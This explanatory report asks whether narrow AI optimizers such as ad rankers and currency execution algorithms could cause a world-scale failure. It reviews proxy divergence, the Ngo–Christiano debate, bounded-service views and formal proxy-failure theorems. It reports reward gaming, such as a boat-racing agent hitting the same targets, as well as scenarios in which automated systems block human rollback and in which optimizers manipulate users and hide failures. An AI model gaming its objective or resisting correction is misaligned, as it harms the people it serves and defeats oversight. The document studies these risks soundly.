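# Can a Narrow AI Optimizer Cause a World-Scale Catastrophe?

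## What is a narrow optimizer, and what would count as a world-scale failure?

A narrow AI optimizer is an automated system that does one job by searching its available actions for those that score highest on some measure. Examples include the rankers that choose the next advertisement or post on a person's phone, and many execution algorithms, which banks and funds use to split a large order for shares or currency into small pieces and place them over minutes or hours. The measure is a stand-in for what the system's owners want, and it leaves out much of it. Whether such a system could cause world-scale harm, or whether its limited set of actions keeps the damage small, depends partly on what "narrow" means and how much harm counts as world-scale.

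### How a ranker chooses an ad or a post

When someone opens Instagram, the system gathers the ads whose audience includes that person. Advertisers have already defined those audiences by age, place and interests, or by supplying a list of customers' email addresses. Software called Andromeda then narrows the ads, which can number in the tens of millions, to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). Larger models score only those few thousand because they require too much computing to run on every ad. *One-Step Retrieval Framework for Real-Time Sponsored Search Ads Using Hierarchical Text Representations* (2026) reports that advertising systems across the industry use a similar process, and proposes a system that removes two of the usual four stages.

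The ads then compete in an auction, which the highest bidder does not always win. Instagram explains to its users that each ad gets a total value score based on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants (visit a site, install an app), and a quality score, which accounts for people hiding the ad and for faults such as sensational wording. The ad with the highest total appears on the screen. The person scrolls past, hides it, clicks or buys, and the models learn from that response to make the next prediction.

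A feed ranker works in much the same way, but without bids. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* gives the formula that Twitter, now X, once published. The formula estimates the chance of each possible reaction to a post, multiplies each chance by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. With invented numbers, if a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20, while a post with a 15% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.17 and ranks lower. In this simplified score, an angry reply adds as much as a grateful one. X's newer code, released in early 2026, drops the hand-made rules and makes the predictions with a model based on Grok, xAI's language model, but PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that it still ranks everything by the predicted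 probability of engagement.

So the target in both cases is a count of things that people do on a screen. When Meta (2026) announced a newer ad-ranking model, it reported 3% more conversions (purchases, sign-ups and the like) and a 5% higher click-through rate among the users it targeted. Neither figure changes if a buyer regrets the purchase or cannot afford it. The quality score in the auction measures some of what a click count misses, mainly annoyance. But as Instagram describes it, the score has no term for effects on a person's sleep, savings or beliefs about their neighbours.

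### How an execution algorithm places an order

*FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report by a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) study group, defines an execution algorithm as a program that buys or sells a set amount of currency according to a user's instructions, with the aim of filling the order. The algorithm splits a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. The simplest rule for doing this, and the most widely used in 2020, is time-slicing, which spaces the child orders evenly. To sell 60 million dollars for yen in an hour, the algorithm sells about a million each minute, with some randomness in the timing to make the pattern harder for other traders to spot. Another rule keeps the algorithm's trades at a steady share of market volume.

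Cutting up the order limits its effect on the price. Selling sixty million dollars at once would use up the best bids and push the price down. Selling slowly avoids that, but it exposes the seller to an hour of price swings, and an algorithm that sells very slowly may never finish. BIS called this a trilemma because no single algorithm can minimise both its effect on the market and its exposure to price swings while making completion as certain as possible.

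More elaborate algorithms put a number on the trade-off and look for the schedule that does best on it. The usual number is implementation shortfall. In *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026), a portfolio manager fixes the stock, the number of shares and a horizon of one-minute steps, and the algorithm has to minimise

shortfall = side × (average price achieved − mid-price at the start),

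where the mid-price is halfway between the best bid and the best offer, and side is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. A fund that buys 60,000 shares at an average of $10.03, when the mid-price at the start was $10.00, has a shortfall of three cents a share, or $1,800.

By the strict definition, a time-slicing rule is not an optimizer, because it follows the clock and searches for nothing, though whoever tuned it may have searched for good settings. The policy trained in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) is clearly an optimizer. It learned by trial and error, in a simulated order book, how to place the pieces of an order to keep shortfall and market impact low, and the paper reports that it outperformed standard approaches.

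It is harder to say how much of this has reached real markets. In 2020 BIS found that machine learning was mostly used offline, to set parameters before trading began. When a learning algorithm did act during live trading, its users often limited it to a finite set of actions, such as choosing whether a child order should wait for a counterparty or accept a worse price to trade at once. In February 2026 the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, still called the use of more advanced AI in financial markets "relatively nascent" (*AI in Trading*, 2026). The same month ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, wrote of the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. Both may be right, since "AI" can mean a statistical model that sets a parameter overnight or a system that makes its own decisions while trading.

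Shortfall counts the algorithm's effect on the price only as a cost to its owner, so it does not include a price move that hurts other traders but costs the owner nothing. *Diverse Approaches* adds a second benchmark, the market's volume-weighted average price over the same period. This is a useful check on a small order but, in live trading, a weak one on a very large order, because an order that makes up most of the hour's volume will almost by construction have an average price close to the hour's average, however far it has moved the price.

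### Proxies and what they stand for

The clicks and the shortfall are proxies, measurable quantities that a system is set to increase or, like the shortfall, to reduce. They stand in for the true objective, which is what the system's owners or society want and which mostly goes unmeasured. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the everyday example of exams. A student who understands a subject tends to pass the exam in it, so the mark is a fair proxy for understanding. But a student under enough pressure to raise the mark may cheat. The mark then goes up while the student's understanding stays the same, or gets worse because cheating took time away from study.

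A proxy has diverged from the true objective when it keeps rising while the objective falls, a pattern economists and computer scientists call Goodhart's law. In the version Karwowski and colleagues studied, optimizing the proxy improves the true objective at first, because the two are correlated, and harms it only past a certain point. This makes the problem hard to catch, since the early results really are good.

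Divergence is common but not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues built thousands of small simulated worlds, drew a true reward and a related proxy at random for each, and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Real proxies are not drawn at random, so we can't use this figure to estimate how often advertising metrics go wrong. Divergence also doesn't necessarily cause a large loss. An execution algorithm with a badly chosen target may cost its owner only a few thousand dollars because it can do so little.

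A system's action space is the set of actions it can take at each step. Formal models define this set separately from the consequences of those actions. A Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts in steps, has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Only the transition function, which describes the world the system acts on, specifies how much an action changes.

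### Three ways to be narrow

A system is narrow in task if its owners ask it to do one thing, narrow in interface if it can act on only a few things, and narrow in capability if it has only a few skills. These limits don't have to occur together, although people tend to speak as if they do. A time-slicing algorithm has all three.

Meta's advertising tools now take more kinds of action to do the same task. The company's Advantage+ suite has the same aim as an ad ranker, which is to get better results for the advertiser. But it also allocates budgets, adjusts bids, picks audiences, chooses placements and generates ad material, according to Meta's post on Andromeda. Meta also reported there that more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in a month.

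*One-Step Retrieval Framework*, by contrast, describes a system with a general type of component behind a tight interface. The system interprets search queries with a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Such models pick up a wide range of skills from their training text. As this one writes, the surrounding software allows it to produce only valid pairs of a search intent and a short abstract, which the system then uses to retrieve matching ads. The model has no obvious way to use whatever else it may know.

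A system can also act widely on very little information. BIS describes "sweeping" algorithms, which search trading venues and take every bid or offer better than a limit price. In its example, an algorithm checks eight venues to sell 60 million dollars and may finish within seconds. It needs little information beyond the limit price and the order size.

A model's size is a poor guide to its capabilities. Meta's newer ranker can scale to around a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), roughly the size people associate with leading chatbots. Recommendation models, however, work mostly with identifiers for things like users, products and pages, and much of Meta's engineering went into the enormous tables that turn each identifier into numbers. A trillion parameters of that sort hold a lot of detail about who responds to what, but they are not evidence that the model can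 plan or write code.

### Four meanings of a broad action space

"Broad" is just as vague. It can refer to the number of actions, the number of kinds of action, how far the effects reach, or how often and in how many copies the system acts. A system can be broad in one of these senses and narrow in another.

An ad ranker is very broad if we count its options, since it has tens of millions of ads to choose from for a single slot. If we count the kinds of action it can take, it is about as narrow as a system can be, because all it can do is put an ad in a slot. Ten times as many ads would give it no way to move money or send an email. But the number of kinds depends on who draws the categories. The software performs the same operation, with a different identifier, whether it displays a shoe ad or a fraudulent investment scheme, but for the person looking at the screen these are different events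 with different consequences. Anyone whose argument rests on a ranker having one kind of action should therefore make clear whose categories they are using.

Reach is how far the effects of a system's actions can extend, and which parts of the world they can affect. It depends on what the system's interface connects to. A sell order that barely moves the price in a busy market can push it down in a thin one. A more exact version of the idea is the reachable set, which is all the states of the world that a system's actions could bring about within a given time. Impact measures in AI safety research build on the related notion of reachability.

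Repetition can also make a narrow optimizer's effects large. Meta describes its ad service as one that reaches billions of people, so a small shift in what the ranker favours is repeated billions of times. BIS estimated that execution algorithms handled 10–20% of spot currency trading in 2020, or $200–400 billion a day. Many providers supplied these programs, most of which were variations on half a dozen designs. Such programs can act together without a common plan. If several of them sell in response to a falling price, each sale can prompt another, an effect that a list of one program's actions would not show. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets*, an analysis by the Dutch markets regulator, treats interactions between trading models as a possible source of self-reinforcing loops that amplify market stress.

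*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues that regulators should limit the length of the action sequences that AI agents carry out on their own, because the more usual measure, the computing power used in training, misses agents that do much of their reasoning after training. Osogami reasons that people design the set of actions an agent can take, so they can leave out any that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a weapon, and each remaining action is harmless under normal conditions. A few of these actions in a row are probably harmless too. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of them are harmless when an optimizer has selected them to work together, because the early ones may bring the world into a state in which an ordinary action is no longer safe.

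Under the resulting rule, if experience shows that all action sequences of a given length carry very low risk, agents may take one more action before a human has to step in. An advantage over older safety measures is that nobody has to observe the state of the world, which is hopeless for something as vague as a global catastrophe. Osogami concedes that length is "not a direct proxy for risk". He claims only that longer sequences widen the range of outcomes an agent can bring about with the same set of actions, including dangerous ones.

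Osogami had planning agents in mind, and his rule fits rankers badly. If we simply count actions, an ad ranker passes any sensible limit almost at once, while the time-slicer with its sixty trades stays far below it, and neither count is very informative. A more useful test would be whether the actions form a sequence, with later choices building on the effects of earlier ones. A ranker that treated every screen as a new problem would be taking a billion separate actions. Retraining complicates this, because yesterday's displays shaped the behaviour from which today's model learned, which creates some connection between the actions even though nobody planned it. Osogami extends his rule from single sequences to networks of actions by several agents, but he says he has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance, which is roughly the situation of trading algorithms at rival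 firms.

### How bad is bad

The mildest failure is a loss to one firm that has no noticeable effect on the rest of the world. For example, an execution algorithm overpays for a block of shares, or an ad ranker spends a client's budget on clicks that never lead to sales. A worse failure disrupts a whole system, which then recovers, as in the American "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and regained most of the loss within the hour.

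Lasting harm across countries goes further. It damages institutions, health or livelihoods in many places at once, for years. The closest legal idea is "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, which Osogami quotes. It covers significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. But the Act ties the term to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so an ad ranker that did the same damage would fall outside the definition. Using that definition would settle this report's question by wording alone. This report therefore uses "world-scale failure" to mean harm that crosses countries and sectors, whatever kind of system produced it.

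The worst case is harm from which humanity could not recover, and only harm of this kind is existential. Such harm could come through extinction or through lock-in, a state in which people can see that an arrangement is harmful but can no longer undo it. Osogami counts human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes as existential risks. A world-scale failure need not be existential. A worldwide depression, for example, would be terrible, but people have recovered from one before.

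The scale measures spread and permanence, so it does not always track the amount of suffering. Violence that ruins one country for a generation is far worse than a bad week on every stock exchange, but under the definition above it is not a world-scale failure unless it spreads. Such violence would still be strong evidence of what a narrow system can do, since a mechanism that works in one country may work in others that use the same product.

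The report also needs a rule for causation, because a ranker or an execution algorithm rarely does harm directly. People read a post and act on it, or other traders see a price and sell. An optimizer counts as a cause if, without its choices, the harm would not have happened or would have stayed small, even if people and institutions also contributed. Deliberate sabotage is treated separately. If someone uses an ad system to spread a forged evacuation order, that person, not the ad system, counts as the cause of the panic.

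The question is whether an optimizer with a narrow task and only one or a few kinds of action can cause a world-scale failure while running as its owners intended and optimizing a proxy that omits most of what people value. The alternative is that having so few kinds of action keeps the harm below that level, no matter how many options the optimizer has, how far its effects reach, or how many copies are running.

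## Why do skeptics think narrowness limits the harm?

The skeptics are mostly arguing against one blog post, *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It describes two ways the future could go badly if nobody works out how to make AI systems try to do what their makers want. In the first, machine learning gets better at raising whatever people can measure, people let it run more of the economy and the state, and the things nobody measures slowly lose out, without any machine rebelling.

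A shop can test a hundred ways to raise sales and keep the ones that work, because it has the sales figures by evening. It can't use trial and error in the same way to make its customers better off in ten years. To make progress on that, people have to understand what they are doing and why it should help. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it speeds up the pursuit of measurable goals far more than the pursuit of other goals. Christiano expected this gap to appear throughout society. Companies would profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, advisers would persuade investors that their money was having an impact, and police forces would suppress complaints and hide their failures.

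Throughout this story, the official figures look excellent, and people gradually lose the ability to see past them. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. When people finally attempt major repairs, "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" works against them.

In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors made a shorter argument about a problem they call proxy gaming, which they support with cases. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for each rat tail, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. In 2016, an AI that OpenAI researchers trained on a boat-racing game found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. Software that selected patients for extra care measured need by past healthcare costs. Because less money had been spent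 on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the software selected fewer than half the black patients it should have.

The healthcare case is the most useful one here because the software only scored patients, yet it harmed sick people without any plan to do so. But Hendrycks and his co-authors get from cases like this to catastrophe by adding more intelligence and more ways to act. Their worst case is a highly powerful agent that pursues a flawed objective to an extreme. A skeptic can therefore accept all of the narrow examples and still doubt that a narrow system could cause a catastrophe.

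### Ngo's case that extreme optimization takes general reasoning

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, published the most detailed reply in 2021. He read Christiano as claiming that competition could push people to use narrow AI systems, trained on easily measured metrics, leading to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He thought this was an exceptional claim with little support. The public case for it consisted of half a blog post and Sam Clarke's further investigation of how such failures might become locked in.

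Ngo also thought the claim had to overcome two things we normally expect of a new technology. The first is that its benefits outweigh its harms. He pointed out that Google's search engine mostly optimizes easily measured metrics, yet people have far better access to information than before it. He expected narrow AI to improve people's ability to steer the future by helping them translate, do research, and make economic policy. The second is that people stop uses of a technology that turn out to be bad for humanity. He admitted that this is less reliable, since plenty of harmful uses continue, but he expected unusually strong support for stopping a catastrophe because it would be unusually harmful.

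Ngo's central objection is that Christiano's examples would require a general system, not a narrow one. A company that wants software to extort money would struggle to train it on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest several months later. If a police force's software aims to lower reported crime, researchers can still survey the public and find the crimes that the police missed. The software would have to prevent or distort those surveys and overcome the people who object. Ngo argues more generally that the world is complex and interlinked, so a system that pushes a measured goal to an extreme while inventive people resist has to take account of many things that nobody measures. That takes reasoning about as powerful and general as a human's. A system that can do this is the misaligned general agent that AI safety researchers already worry about.

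The second half of the objection is that as systems become more general, it gets easier to give them vague goals. People can do well at a new task after a few examples, and they can follow loosely worded instructions. Ngo therefore asked why an AI flexible enough to be dangerous couldn't learn what people actually want. If the answer is that it would learn the wrong goals and then deceive people about them, the argument is again about general agents.

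"Narrow" here means narrow in capability, and in that sense the argument is strong against the cases Ngo chose. An ad ranker will not suppress a crime survey. But the argument depends on inventive people pushing back. Nobody resisted the healthcare software's bias while it was unknown, and the software did its damage without clever reasoning. People can also supply the reasoning that a narrow system lacks. An advertiser who learns which claims get clicks will write more of them, and can plan months ahead even though the ranker plans nothing. If narrow systems do great harm, it will probably be where opposition is late or weak, or where people adapt to what the system measures and do the planning it can't.

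### Whether competition forces the issue, and whether anyone can stop it

Christiano's story needs pressure that makes people keep using harmful systems, and Ngo doubted that the pressure would be strong enough. He asked what would make a police department hand over so much power that software could deceive and coerce people against the department's own wishes. Voters don't watch politicians closely enough to force them into ruthless optimization of anything. He wrote that he would welcome it if voters had even modest influence over police forces and armies. The biggest technology companies hold hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, which gives them slack, and governments can punish them. Finance, healthcare and education are heavily regulated to prevent much smaller risks than the one Christiano described. Economies grow mainly through innovation, which is hard to measure.

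He did concede that some races to the bottom are plausible, such as addictive newsfeeds, but he didn't think most companies would depend much on such markets. This is a big concession for this report's question, because feeds are one of the two systems at issue.

Rivalry between countries worried him a little more. In a new cold war, each side might sacrifice some of its values for a temporary advantage. But he expected military advantage to come from a few pivotal technologies, which would not require a country to remake its whole society. He also thought governments that wanted faster growth would supervise their companies more closely.

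He also doubted that the economy would become too complicated for anyone to repair. He thought a highly automated economy would in some ways be easier to understand than the present one, because planners could track more quantities and analyze them with better tools. He saw no reason why millions of optimizers with simple goals would push in one direction, and he expected their effects mostly to cancel out.

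This cancelling argument relies on there being many systems, not on any of the three senses of "narrow" from the previous section. Random errors cancel, but systems that copy each other or respond to the same signal make errors in the same direction. BIS found that most execution algorithms were variations on half a dozen designs, and they all respond to the same prices. Feed rankers at competing companies all predict engagement. Neither Ngo nor his critics in the discussion gave evidence on how correlated such systems are in practice.

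The strongest disagreement is over whether people could reverse the damage. Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued in a 2019 comment on Christiano's post that partial failures are unstable. He predicted that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo things "like Facebook click-maximization manipulation", while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all control. On this view, feeds and trading programs are unlikely to wear society down slowly over a long period, because people would either repair the damage or end up much worse off.

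In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why the repairs might stop working. Once automated systems do almost everything in the economy, he said, people who want to roll back the change have no other workforce to turn to, and the systems are powerful enough to stop them. This answers Ngo only if the systems have interests that a rollback would threaten and the ability to defend them, and an ad ranker has neither. The people who earn money from it have both, but then the obstacles are the company's lobbying and its users' habits, which governments have sometimes overcome.

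### The exception for manipulation

Ngo made an exception to his argument for the systems that interest us most. He thought narrow AI might become very good at manipulating people's emotions even if it could not out-argue them. This is plausible because huge numbers of people can give detailed feedback, and that data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. The task is also fairly isolated, since whether a message works on one person depends little on the rest of the world.

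Ad ranking has all three features. A ranker gets billions of responses, treats each person more or less separately, and can keep using what it learned last year. So even by the skeptic's own account, extreme optimization in this domain doesn't require general reasoning.

Ngo still expected addictive products to be a large public health problem rather than a catastrophe. Many people avoid heroin because they know what it does, and he expected similar knowledge to spread even about a feed that addictive, along with tools such as website blockers. He worried more about political campaigns that use AI propaganda to provoke strong emotions and justify extreme measures, which could make a totalitarian takeover more likely. He also considered targeted manipulation of individual politicians, but thought it would quickly become illegal once people had seen convincing demonstrations.

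In these political cases a person intends the result. If a ranker increases anger because anger gets clicks, and nobody intends any political effect, the case falls between Ngo's categories. The experiments on feeds bear on whether that happens on a scale that matters. The comparison with heroin also has a weakness, because a person can avoid a drug by not taking it but can't avoid living among neighbours who use the feed.

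Ngo also briefly discussed the risk that if a single AI system ran the electricity grid or the internet, one bug could cause a global disaster. He thought this was a predictable problem that ordinary precautions would handle, especially since people already distrust AI. This is a different worry from proxy divergence, but in raising it Ngo conceded that a system with little general intelligence could do worldwide damage if enough depended on it.

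### Christiano's answers

Christiano replied in the comments that Ngo had misread him and that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. The systems he described optimize easily measured objectives, which he considered mostly a separate matter from how general they are. He confirmed that the systems in the first half of his story understand the world in detail. People do the trial and error, choosing among systems by their results without understanding how the systems work. Ngo added a note to his essay saying that he no longer fully endorsed the section, but left it up for reference.

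Christiano never argued that narrow optimizers could ruin the world, although people sometimes cite his 2019 post as the standard argument for that claim. He even accepted a version of Ngo's view, writing that if we call every system that steers the future "agentic", then he agrees that non-agentic reasoning isn't concerning.

Some of Christiano's other answers do bear on narrow systems. To the point about weak competition, he replied that he was predicting that measurable goals would become easier to pursue than other goals, not that competition would become fiercer. He expected organizations pursuing measurable goals to do better and end up controlling more resources. This also answers the cancelling argument, because selection can move a whole population in one direction without any coordination. Ngo objected that Christiano's argument holds only where success depends on somebody looking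 at a metric, since a company that maximizes this year's revenue growth may go bankrupt. Christiano replied that long-run survival, money and user numbers are also easy to measure, and that firms exploit the connection between these and their short-term targets.

He agreed that the benefits of narrow AI could be enormous, but he was concerned about people's relative influence. Only human reasoning has steered the future so far, and if other kinds of reasoning join in, people can become richer while having less say over it.

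Ngo then asked whether a world full of feeds like Facebook's newsfeed would be very concerning in the long run. He considered the newsfeed a weak sort of steering towards political polarization, without agency. Christiano said the feed steers the world towards polarization in roughly the sense that a toaster steers it towards toast. The feed picks posts for their short-term effect, so any polarization is a by-product of a chance association. He saw no reason why improving the feed would make it better at polarizing the world, just as improving a toaster doesn't make it better at changing the world. If the feed chose posts because they would increase polarization years later, he would call that steering.

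He thought A/B testing was much closer to steering the future. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps whichever does better on some measure. If the company ran such tests over more users and longer periods, it really would be steering the future towards that measure. An A/B tester has about the smallest possible set of actions, since it only keeps one version or the other. It can steer because someone measures the long-term result and chooses between versions based on it. The number of kinds of action matters little, though the designers who write the versions supply variety that the tester lacks. Christiano agreed with Ngo that even this would steer the very long-term future only if systems could generalize beyond the periods on which people had tested them.

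The toaster comparison shows that polarization isn't a feed's objective, but not that the harm is small. Refrigerators weren't designed to thin the ozone layer, and making them better at cooling didn't make them more dangerous. Their coolant did the damage as a side effect, because hundreds of millions of machines used it, and governments eventually agreed to phase the chemicals out. The ozone case is probably a better guide to narrow optimizers than the toaster, and it supports both sides, since the harm was worldwide and people stopped it.

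### Training for the short run, checking in the long run

The later comments discussed how far the effects of training on short-term measures extend. Ngo argued that trying to lower reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with lowering it over a year. Christiano partly agreed. He wrote that maximizing wealth over 100 minutes is almost useless as preparation for maximizing it over a year, except in domains like day trading, where the market continuously prices the trader's holdings and the price is a good summary of future prospects. In most of the economy, then, a system trained on quick feedback will be bad at pursuing its proxy over long periods, but trading is an exception, and narrow optimizers already work there.

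Ngo also distinguished the feedback used to train a system from the checks used to judge whether it is doing a good job once deployed. Training feedback has to be cheap because developers need so much of it, but the later checks can be much more expensive. A system that has never trained on those checks has had no opportunity to learn to game them, so they should reveal whether it is doing a bad job. One commenter guessed that such checks could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per case as training feedback. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems.

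Christiano thought the gap would be smaller because developers will search for training methods that also do well on the expensive checks. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. He also pointed out that extending the horizon from one second to one month covers about six powers of ten, and extending it to two years adds only about one more. Neither claimed certainty. Ngo ended up "much more sympathetic" to the argument than he had been when he thought it was about narrow systems, and Christiano said he realized from the exchange that he had glossed over the key point in his post.

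This part of the debate matters for feeds because companies can measure how a ranker affects users' wellbeing over several months, and occasionally do. Ngo's argument assumes that someone looks at the results and acts on them, and that the harm shows up in individual users' answers. Harm to a country's politics wouldn't show up in a study conducted entirely within that country, because users who got the other version of the ranker would live with the consequences too.

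### Bounded services, specialists and limited permissions

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a different case, based on narrowness of task. Drexler objects that people model superintelligence as a mind inside a rational agent, when actual AI systems look nothing like that and instead perform services. *AI Services CAIS*, a short definition on the LessWrong forum, describes an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The opposite is an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. A service can be far better than any human at its task and still have no goal that would keep it acting after the task is finished.

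An execution algorithm fits the definition because it has one order to fill and a deadline. A feed ranker fits it for each screen it fills, but the company runs it for years over billions of people, so bounds on each decision don't bound the total effect. Drexler's model also allows narrow parts to make up a general system. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later restatement that accounts for large language models, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, and those services can include AI research. Anyone reassured by bounded services therefore has to explain who connects them and what limits the combination.

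In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats specialization, or narrowness of capability, as a safety measure. A system that excels at one kind of work but lacks the skills for gaining power, such as hacking or persuasion, is less likely to get out of control. Carlsmith is writing about AI that deliberately seeks power, so his point is a reason not to expect a takeover by an ad ranker, but it leaves open how much harm the ranker could do without seeking power.

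The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws a similar boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He locates the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would leave much more freedom to systems that lack one of them. By generality he means breadth of both tasks and capabilities. Rankers have a lot of autonomy, since no human approves each post. An ad ranker is still outside Aguirre's region of greatest danger because it isn't general. But even if the danger is greatest in that region, it could still be large elsewhere.

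Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, emphasize permissions more. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people decide how much power a system gets, and that companies won't let AI make consequential decisions until it has been reliable in less important ones. A system that pursued its target with absurd literalness would fail the early trials. This argument relies on narrowness of interface, at least until the system earns more access. It answers stories about a factory AI that destroys everything to make more of its product well, but it works less well when a proxy diverges from the true objective only late in optimization. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, when optimization did harm the true objective, the objective had improved first, and a system like that would pass its trials. Small trials can also miss harm that appears only when thousands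 of copies run at once.

Some writers on AI safety add that buyers will prefer agents with bounded actions, because nobody wants a faulty agent to lose all their digital resources. These bounds don't have to make an agent weak, since a chess program considers only legal moves and is still far stronger than any human. For finance, they imagine a trading agent that copies a pure profit-seeker's trades when they are legal and otherwise makes no trade. This might take two training runs instead of one, which is expensive but possible. But they note that profit can be measured daily while courts take years to rule, so training an agent on legality is much harder than training it on profit. They also expect buyers to become less cautious as systems approach superintelligence and owners want them to act more broadly.

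Trading agents and ad-buying tools are also narrow in their interface, and buyers who are cautious about them are protecting themselves. A fund has a strong reason to stop its trading agent from emptying the fund's account, but much less reason to care if the agent's legal sales deepen a crash for others. Ad buyers don't seem to have been especially cautious, since Meta's Advantage+ tools now choose audiences, bids and budgets for them.

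### The arguments and the evidence that would count against them

1. **Extreme optimization needs general reasoning.** This fails if a system without a broad understanding of the world kept raising its proxy for years while the true objective fell, despite serious attempts to stop it. Emotional manipulation is where Ngo himself thought this could happen.

2. **People stop harmful uses.** A harm that regulators understood, had the legal power to end, and still left in place for a decade would be strong evidence against this. So would a harm that became irreversible before anyone noticed it.

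3. **Simple optimizers cancel out.** We would need to see the opposite in data from many independently owned systems, with their actions lining up, above all under stress.

4. **Competition is too weak to force harmful choices.** The telling case would be a company that gave up a harmful metric, lost its users to rivals that kept it, and then went back.

5. **Expensive checks catch what cheap training signals miss.** Evidence against this would be a system that did well in long, careful evaluations of its users while the wider society got worse because of it.

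6. **Bounded tasks have bounded effects.** Large harm from a long series of small, completed jobs would count against this, as would harm from several narrow services that nobody had considered together.

7. **Danger requires broad skills or a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence.** One world-scale failure caused by a specialized system would refute the strong version, in which nothing else is dangerous. Carlsmith and Aguirre need only the weaker claim that such failures are much less likely, and a single case wouldn't settle that.

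8. **Owners and buyers keep permissions tight.** Buyers who grant wide control to systems with short track records would count against this. So would harm done entirely within tight permissions, which would show that the limits had protected the wrong people.

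## Does the theory of proxy failure require a broad action space?

The best-known formal model of proxy divergence, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), does not specify an action space. In the model, a machine changes the world to raise a score that omits some of the things a person values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine can bring about any state of the world that the available resources permit, so anyone who applies their results to an ad ranker has to ask how many of those states the ranker can reach.

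### The model and its recommender

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that the person values. The person's true utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A cost function C(s) also rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. This constraint represents limited money, time or attention, so past a certain point, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute k also has a minimum value, bₖ.

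The person writes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and gives it to the machine. The machine then changes the state bit by bit, along any route through feasible states, until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, subject to the limit A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100, which represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, where diversity and well-being are high. As it optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off, and then drops below where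 it started. The same thing happened with every other pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

As an illustration, suppose the proxy is A + B, and the system starts with A and B at 2 and C and D at 6. True utility is 16, and the system has used only 80 of its 100 units. It can therefore raise A and B to about 3.7 each without taking anything from C or D, which brings utility to 19.5. After that, every gain in A or B comes out of C or D. If the system cuts those two equally, utility still rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as the proxy reaches its peak, with A and B at 7.1 and C and D at 0. The proxy rises smoothly from 4 to 14.1 throughout, with no change to mark where optimization became harmful.

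### What the two theorems establish

By Theorem 1, if the process settles at a state z, then zₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits, meaning that each omitted attribute is at its floor. To see why, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its floor at z. The machine could cut it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the process could not have ended at z.

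This argument requires that the machine can lower the omitted attribute and that doing so frees up resources for something the proxy rewards, but it doesn't require the machine to be intelligent. A feed ranker can make this kind of trade with screen space, by taking it from one sort of post and giving it to another. It can't gain clicks by depleting fish stocks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that the end state may not be bad, since some omitted attributes may matter very little.

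Theorem 2 covers how bad things get. It uses a condition called compactness, which here means roughly that if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u has to be closed and bounded. If that holds, then for any u you name, however terrible, and any omitted attribute k, there is some depth B such that

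if bₖ < B, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

The converse is also true, so compactness is exactly the condition under which this guarantee holds.

For any disaster you choose, the theorem gives a floor low enough to produce it. Once the floors are fixed, the damage has a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this condition, although their introduction comes close to the common summary that "any incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad". Their recommender illustrates the condition. Its limit on attention uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention and lower the proxy. Even if diversity and well-being had no floors, the system in the example above would leave them at 0 and true utility at 14.1. The best possible utility is 20, so the loss from any starting point is at most 5.9.

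### Neth's objections and his replacement conditions

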